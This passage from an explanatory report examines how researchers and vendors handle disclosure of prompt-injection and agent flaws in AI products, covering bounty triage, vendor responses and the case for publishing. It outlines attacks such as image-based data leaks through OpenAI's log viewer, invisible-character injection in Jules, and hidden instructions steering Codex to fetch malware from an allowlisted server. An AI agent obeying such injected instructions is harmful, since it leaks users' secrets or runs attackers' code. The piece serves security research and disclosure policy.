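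2. The tool detects the suspicious answer and blocks it, so no image loads and nothing leaks.
3. The blocked conversation goes to a developer for review, and the developer opens it in OpenAI's log viewer.
4. The viewer displays the answer as a formatted page, requests the image, and sends the customer's details to the attacker.

The app's own defence had worked, and OpenAI's viewer undid it. OpenAI had already begun to block such images in ChatGPT.

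PromptArmor sent four follow-ups with steps and clarifications. On 4 December, Bugcrowd, which handled triage for OpenAI, closed the report as "not applicable". After PromptArmor went public, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, and on 22 January 2026 it reopened the report and said a fix was under way. OpenAI had not seen the original report because Bugcrowd's reviewers had handled it. PromptArmor acknowledges that these flaws are hard to fit into existing categories. But this leak was well known, and the reviewers had more than two weeks and a step-by-step demonstration.

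Reviewers also have a great deal to read. In September 2025 Google's report form warned that around 90% of the reports it received described no security vulnerability. At about 200 reports a week, that would leave some 20 that did. AI tools have since made plausible reports very cheap to write, and several large programmes restricted submissions in 2026:

- In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.
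- By early August, Apple had capped the number of open reports, as Ticong (2026) describes in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, links the flood to a serious flaw that got lost among the bad reports.
- On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which covers software such as the Go programming language. It said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, and promised an update in early 2027, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

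Reviewers overloaded with reports are more likely to reject them hastily, and vendors have a reason to want exclusions that reviewers can apply in seconds. But overload cannot explain the whole pattern, because OpenAI dismissed Rehberger's reports on ChatGPT well before programmes cut back in 2026, and the programmes that did so mostly deal with conventional software.

### What the four largest programmes accept now

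Google created a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that its managers admitted "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one of Google's examples of a qualifying bug, an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward for a bug that lets an attacker steal sensitive data is $15,000.

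All four companies now accept at least some reports of injection that leaks data, though on different terms.

| Company | Position on injection that leaks data | Conditions and exclusions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In scope of the safety bounty when a third party hijacks an agent | Must work at least 50% of the time; jailbreaks excluded | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | In scope, as it told Rehberger after reversing its decision | Its policy separately invites reports of "model safety concerns", as Piao and colleagues quote it | October 2025 |
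| Google | In scope of the AI reward programme | Known issues earn nothing, including those on the Antigravity list | October and November 2025 |
| Microsoft | "Critical" or "Important", depending on what the victim has to do | Must affect someone other than the attacker; known flaws and patterns under broad mitigation usually earn nothing | April 2026 (bounty), June 2026 (severity table) |

A new version of the party leak in Microsoft's Copilot would probably rate as "Important", because the user has to ask for a summary. The highest reward at that level is $4,000 in Microsoft's category for manipulated model responses, or $6,000 if the report also qualifies as information disclosure. Code injection of the same severity pays up to $20,000. If Microsoft were already working on a general defence against image leaks, the researcher might receive nothing, even though the flaw would count as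 a security vulnerability under Microsoft's table.

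## Should researchers publish a flaw that the vendor will not fix?

When a vendor closes a report or stops answering, the researcher can drop the matter, keep arguing in private, or publish. Rehberger published 29 posts about AI products in August 2025, several on flaws the vendors had not fixed. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard published a flaw in the code editor Cursor, seven months after reporting it.

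### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger modelled the name and format of his series, the Month of AI Bugs, on the Month of Browser Bugs of July 2006, in which the security researcher H. D. Moore published a browser flaw every day. Rehberger wrote mostly about coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. According to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he wanted to raise awareness of prompt injection and draw attention to unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action".

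Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists all 29 posts. A check of Rehberger's own disclosure notes in ten of them gives the following picture.

| Product | Maker | Posts | Reported | Status when Rehberger published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 1 | October 2024 | No answer about a fix |
| Codex | OpenAI | 2 | 10 June 2025 | Closed as "Not Applicable" the same day |
| Devin | Cognition | 6, 7, 8 | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answer |
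| Jules | Google | 15 | 26 May 2025 | Underlying flaw accepted as valid in 2024, not fixed |
| Amp | Sourcegraph | 5, 16, 17 | 14 June 2025 (posts 16 and 17) | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | AWS | 19 | 5 July 2025 | Fixed |

Four of the ten posts describe flaws that the vendor had fixed, and the other six describe flaws with no confirmed fix. Other records show fixes for the flaws in three of those six. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) dates the fix for one, in a tool that gives AI models access to files, to 1 July. Rehberger (2025), in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, dates Anthropic's fix for Claude Code to 6 June and Microsoft's fix for GitHub Copilot to 12 August, the day he published the Copilot flaw.

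In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) suggested that so many flaws remained open because vendors could close most of them only by making the tool much less useful. Devin's unrestricted internet access fits this explanation, because it helps Devin do its job but also lets a hijacked agent send secrets anywhere.

It doesn't fit two of the other flaws, because Sourcegraph fixed the same ones in Amp:

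- Devin had the familiar image leak, as Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes. Amp had it too, and Sourcegraph quickly closed it.
- Jules followed instructions written in characters that screens do not display but models can read. Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* traces the flaw to a report that Google accepted in February 2024. Sourcegraph appears to have solved the problem in Amp by cleaning the text before the model reads it, according to Embrace the Red's *Amp Code*.

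Publication had mixed results. By December 2025 OpenAI had closed the bypass in ChatGPT, but Google still had not stopped its models from reading the invisible characters. AWS had repaired Amazon Q in July without assigning a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that companies use to track vulnerabilities. AWS's bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), came out on 7 October and mentioned Rehberger's posts. For Amazon Q, publication probably got users an official notice rather than a repair.

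### Mindgard and Cursor

The flaw in Cursor was in how it searched for Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and did not involve the AI model. Programmers often copy repositories, which are folders of code, from strangers on the internet. When someone opened a repository on Windows, the places Cursor searched for Git included the repository itself. If the repository contained a program named git.exe, Cursor ran it without asking. Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy demonstrated this with a renamed copy of Windows Calculator, which kept opening new windows for as long as the project was open.

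Portnoy (2026), in *Cursor 0day*, gives the history of the report:

- 15 December 2025: Mindgard emails the report to Cursor.
- 15 January 2026: After Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact, Cursor's head of security explains that an automated invitation to its private HackerOne programme had failed. Mindgard resubmits the report there.
- 16 January: The programme closes the report as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objects, and HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report.
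- 20 January: HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details.
- February to April: Mindgard asks for updates, both through HackerOne and directly, and hears nothing from Cursor.
- 1 June: Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish.
- 14 July: Mindgard publishes the full details.

Cursor was handling other reports during this time. On 13 February it published an advisory about a different Git flaw that another firm had found (The Hacker News, 2026).

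The day after Mindgard published, Cursor replied in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* that the flaw was outside its bounty because customers decide which repositories to open. It pointed to Workspace Trust, as Microsoft did in the Copilot Chat case, and admitted that it should have answered Mindgard sooner. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* objects that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard accepts that Cursor may decide which reports earn a bounty, but considers the safety of Cursor's customers a separate question.

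The flaw received a CVE on 17 July with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, according to *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* cites Mindgard's post and an advisory from the firm VulnCheck, but no advisory from Cursor.

Cursor has since fixed the flaw. In August it announced that the editor now ignores any copy of Git in the open folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The date of the fix is less clear. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* that Cursor patched the flaw just before Mindgard published, and a spokesperson quoted in the press gave the date as 13 July. But The Hacker News found no fix on 15 July, and Cursor's statement that day did not mention one. If the July date is right, Cursor fixed the flaw six weeks after Mindgard said it would publish, then defended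 the old behaviour without telling customers that it had changed.

### The case for publishing

Rehberger and Portnoy argue that users need to know about a flaw to protect themselves. Rehberger makes this argument in Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, after more than 120 days without a fix. Someone who knows an agent can leak passwords can keep passwords away from it or stop using it. One Cursor customer wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that their security team had paused use of the product after Mindgard's disclosure.

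Publication can help even when a fix exists. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security reported that Cursor's command-line agent could run a stranger's commands before asking whether the user trusted the project. Cursor moved the commands behind the trust prompt within three days, then closed the report as informative and published no advisory, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*. Manifold's post in August gave people on older versions a reason to update. Manifold also warned in the post that the agent still ran these commands outside its sandbox.

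A public warning protects only the users who see it, and attackers have more reason than most users to look for one. On 1 September, Manifold disclosed eight flaws in seven coding agents, four of them unpatched, as The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports. A link to the disclosure on the programmers' forum Hacker News received three points and one comment.

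Another argument for publishing is that secrecy may protect nothing, because other people have already found the flaw. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, notes that five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates. Two other researchers had also reported the GitHub Copilot flaw that Rehberger found. In June 2026 the firm Cymulate published the git.exe weakness in several AI coding tools, and Cursor had closed Cymulate's report as informative too. Duplicates show that other researchers know about a flaw, which is weaker evidence that criminals do, but they suggest that the flaw is easy to find. In the git.exe case, Cymulate had made the technique public before Mindgard published.

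A vendor that denies there is a flaw also has little basis for asking researchers to keep it secret. Google Project Zero applies this principle by treating bugs that vendors won't patch as open to public discussion. Rehberger's report on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is an example. Codex had no internet access by default, but users could allow connections to a list of 71 domains called "Common Dependencies". The list included azure.com, where anyone can rent a server, so hidden instructions in a bug report could lead Codex to run malware controlled from that server. OpenAI invited feedback on the list in its documentation but closed his report within a day. Embrace the Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* explains that he thought developers should know the list was unsafe.

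A decision to close a report may not reflect the vendor's considered view. Anthropic reversed its decision on the Files API within days, and in the log-viewer case OpenAI had not seen the report that Bugcrowd closed. A researcher who publishes immediately may expose users to a flaw that the company would have fixed if the right person had read the report. This is a good reason to appeal once, with a stronger demonstration, before publishing, but not to wait indefinitely.

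### The case against

Publishing a flaw before a patch exists tells attackers about it while users remain exposed. In January 2015, Chris Betz of Microsoft criticized Google on these grounds for publishing a Windows flaw two days before a scheduled patch. The danger has grown since then because AI tools can turn a small clue into a working attack. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy posted a fix for a piece of web software and within ten minutes saw strangers testing his server for the flaw it fixed.

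Portnoy accepts that full disclosure is dangerous and calls it the "nuclear option", but he argues that silence leaves users falsely believing they are safe. Betz's complaint is strongest when a patch is on its way, because users then clearly benefit from a short delay. When a vendor has refused to fix a flaw, or has said nothing for months, nobody can say when the delay would end.

Some flaws in AI products also have no complete fix, so publishing them may put users at risk without getting the product repaired. Willison's observation about the Month of AI Bugs supports this objection. But vendors can usually take partial measures, such as restricting which servers an agent may contact or asking the user to approve risky actions, both of which Rehberger recommended to Cognition. Users can also change how they use a product, even if the vendor changes nothing. The invisible characters in Jules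 are a harder case for people who favour publication, because Google left that flaw open for months after Rehberger's post even though other companies had found ways to deal with it.

Researchers may also have a commercial motive to publish. Mindgard and Manifold sell security services, and Mindgard's post about Cursor ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Portnoy says the firm puts "security first, publicity second". HackerOne reproduced the flaw, so his commercial interest doesn't make the finding less credible, but it is a reason to check the claims around it. Mindgard presented the flaw in July as unpatched, but when The Hacker News asked, it said the last version it had tested was from 30 April. Another test on the day of publication would have shown whether Cursor had already fixed the flaw. Rehberger has a less obvious commercial interest in his findings and paid $500 for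 access to Devin, though publication also builds a researcher's reputation.

### Between silence and full disclosure

Researchers can reduce the danger by publishing a warning that leaves out some of what an attacker needs. Rehberger held back the exact instructions for his ChatGPT attack while OpenAI's fix was uncertain, but he published those for his Codex attack, which OpenAI had declined to fix. Withholding the instructions helps most when they take skill to write, as they did for the Files API attack, where Claude often refused to comply. It helps less with agents that obey almost any instruction, and Rehberger reports that the same hidden text often works on several products.

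Mindgard had almost no details of the Cursor flaw to withhold, because anyone who knew the file's name knew the attack. It advised companies to block the program from running inside project folders, which they could do only if they knew which program to block. It advised individuals to open unfamiliar repositories in a disposable virtual machine. Mindgard could have told individuals this without revealing the flaw, although a vague warning would have been easier to ignore.

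Rehberger likewise advised Jules users to keep private code and passwords away from the tool, and to read its proposed plan before letting it work. Such measures are less reliable than a fix because each user has to remember them, and some require giving up much of what the product is for.

Telling the vendor the publication date gives it a last chance to act. At Google's request, Rehberger sent the company his posts about Jules a week in advance, but he had heard nothing about a fix by the time he published. Mindgard gave HackerOne six weeks' notice, though its timeline does not show whether HackerOne told Cursor. If Cursor did fix the flaw on 13 July, the approaching publication may have been the reason.

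A researcher can also take the case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Under its 45-day rule, CERT/CC would have published the Cursor flaw, along with any statement from Cursor, at the end of January 2026, almost six months before Mindgard did. Readers would not have had to rely on a firm with a commercial interest. Portnoy's timeline mentions only HackerOne, which was running the programme for Cursor.

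### What bounty terms and safe harbour allow

Researchers who report through a bounty platform may not be free to choose among these options. Under HackerOne's and Bugcrowd's current rules, closing a report does not by itself release the researcher from confidentiality. A vendor can therefore reject a report, pay nothing, and still object to the researcher publishing the flaw.

The Cursor case shows how a researcher can become subject to such rules. Mindgard first reported the flaw by email, and Cursor then moved the report into a private bounty programme. Mindgard published exactly 180 days after submitting the report to HackerOne. But the 180-day period in HackerOne's last-resort rule starts with a formal request to publish, and Mindgard had announced its intention only 43 days before publishing. HackerOne gave Mindgard guidance on disclosure on 3 June. Portnoy does not reveal that guidance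 or quote the programme's terms, so it is unclear whether Mindgard had permission to publish.

Many disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the vendor's rules. A researcher who breaks those rules by publishing may lose that protection as well as a bounty. Someone who tests a product outside the programme's scope may also lose the protection, depending on how the vendor has worded its promise. Piao and colleagues describe the protection as "some degree of safe harbor" and cite earlier research that found programme terms often ambiguous.

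In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and co-authors argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage honest research, because the bans meant to stop misuse also cover people who test a model's weaknesses. They asked companies to commit to two broader protections. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed established disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from account suspension. The technical safe harbour matters particularly for AI products, because a researcher who loses an account can no longer test the product or check whether a fix works.

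*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard report forms and for disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of AI flaws and legally protect the people who report them. Such a programme would have less reason to close a report of a data leak because a reviewer had classed it as a safety matter. The paper also proposes a shared system for passing reports to every company a flaw affects. This could have helped with the invisible characters, since a weakness in Google's models carries over into products that other companies build on them. Neither proposal alone would give researchers the right to publish after a vendor has closed a report. Vendors and platforms would have to change their confidentiality terms, for example by letting them lapse when a report closes without a fix.
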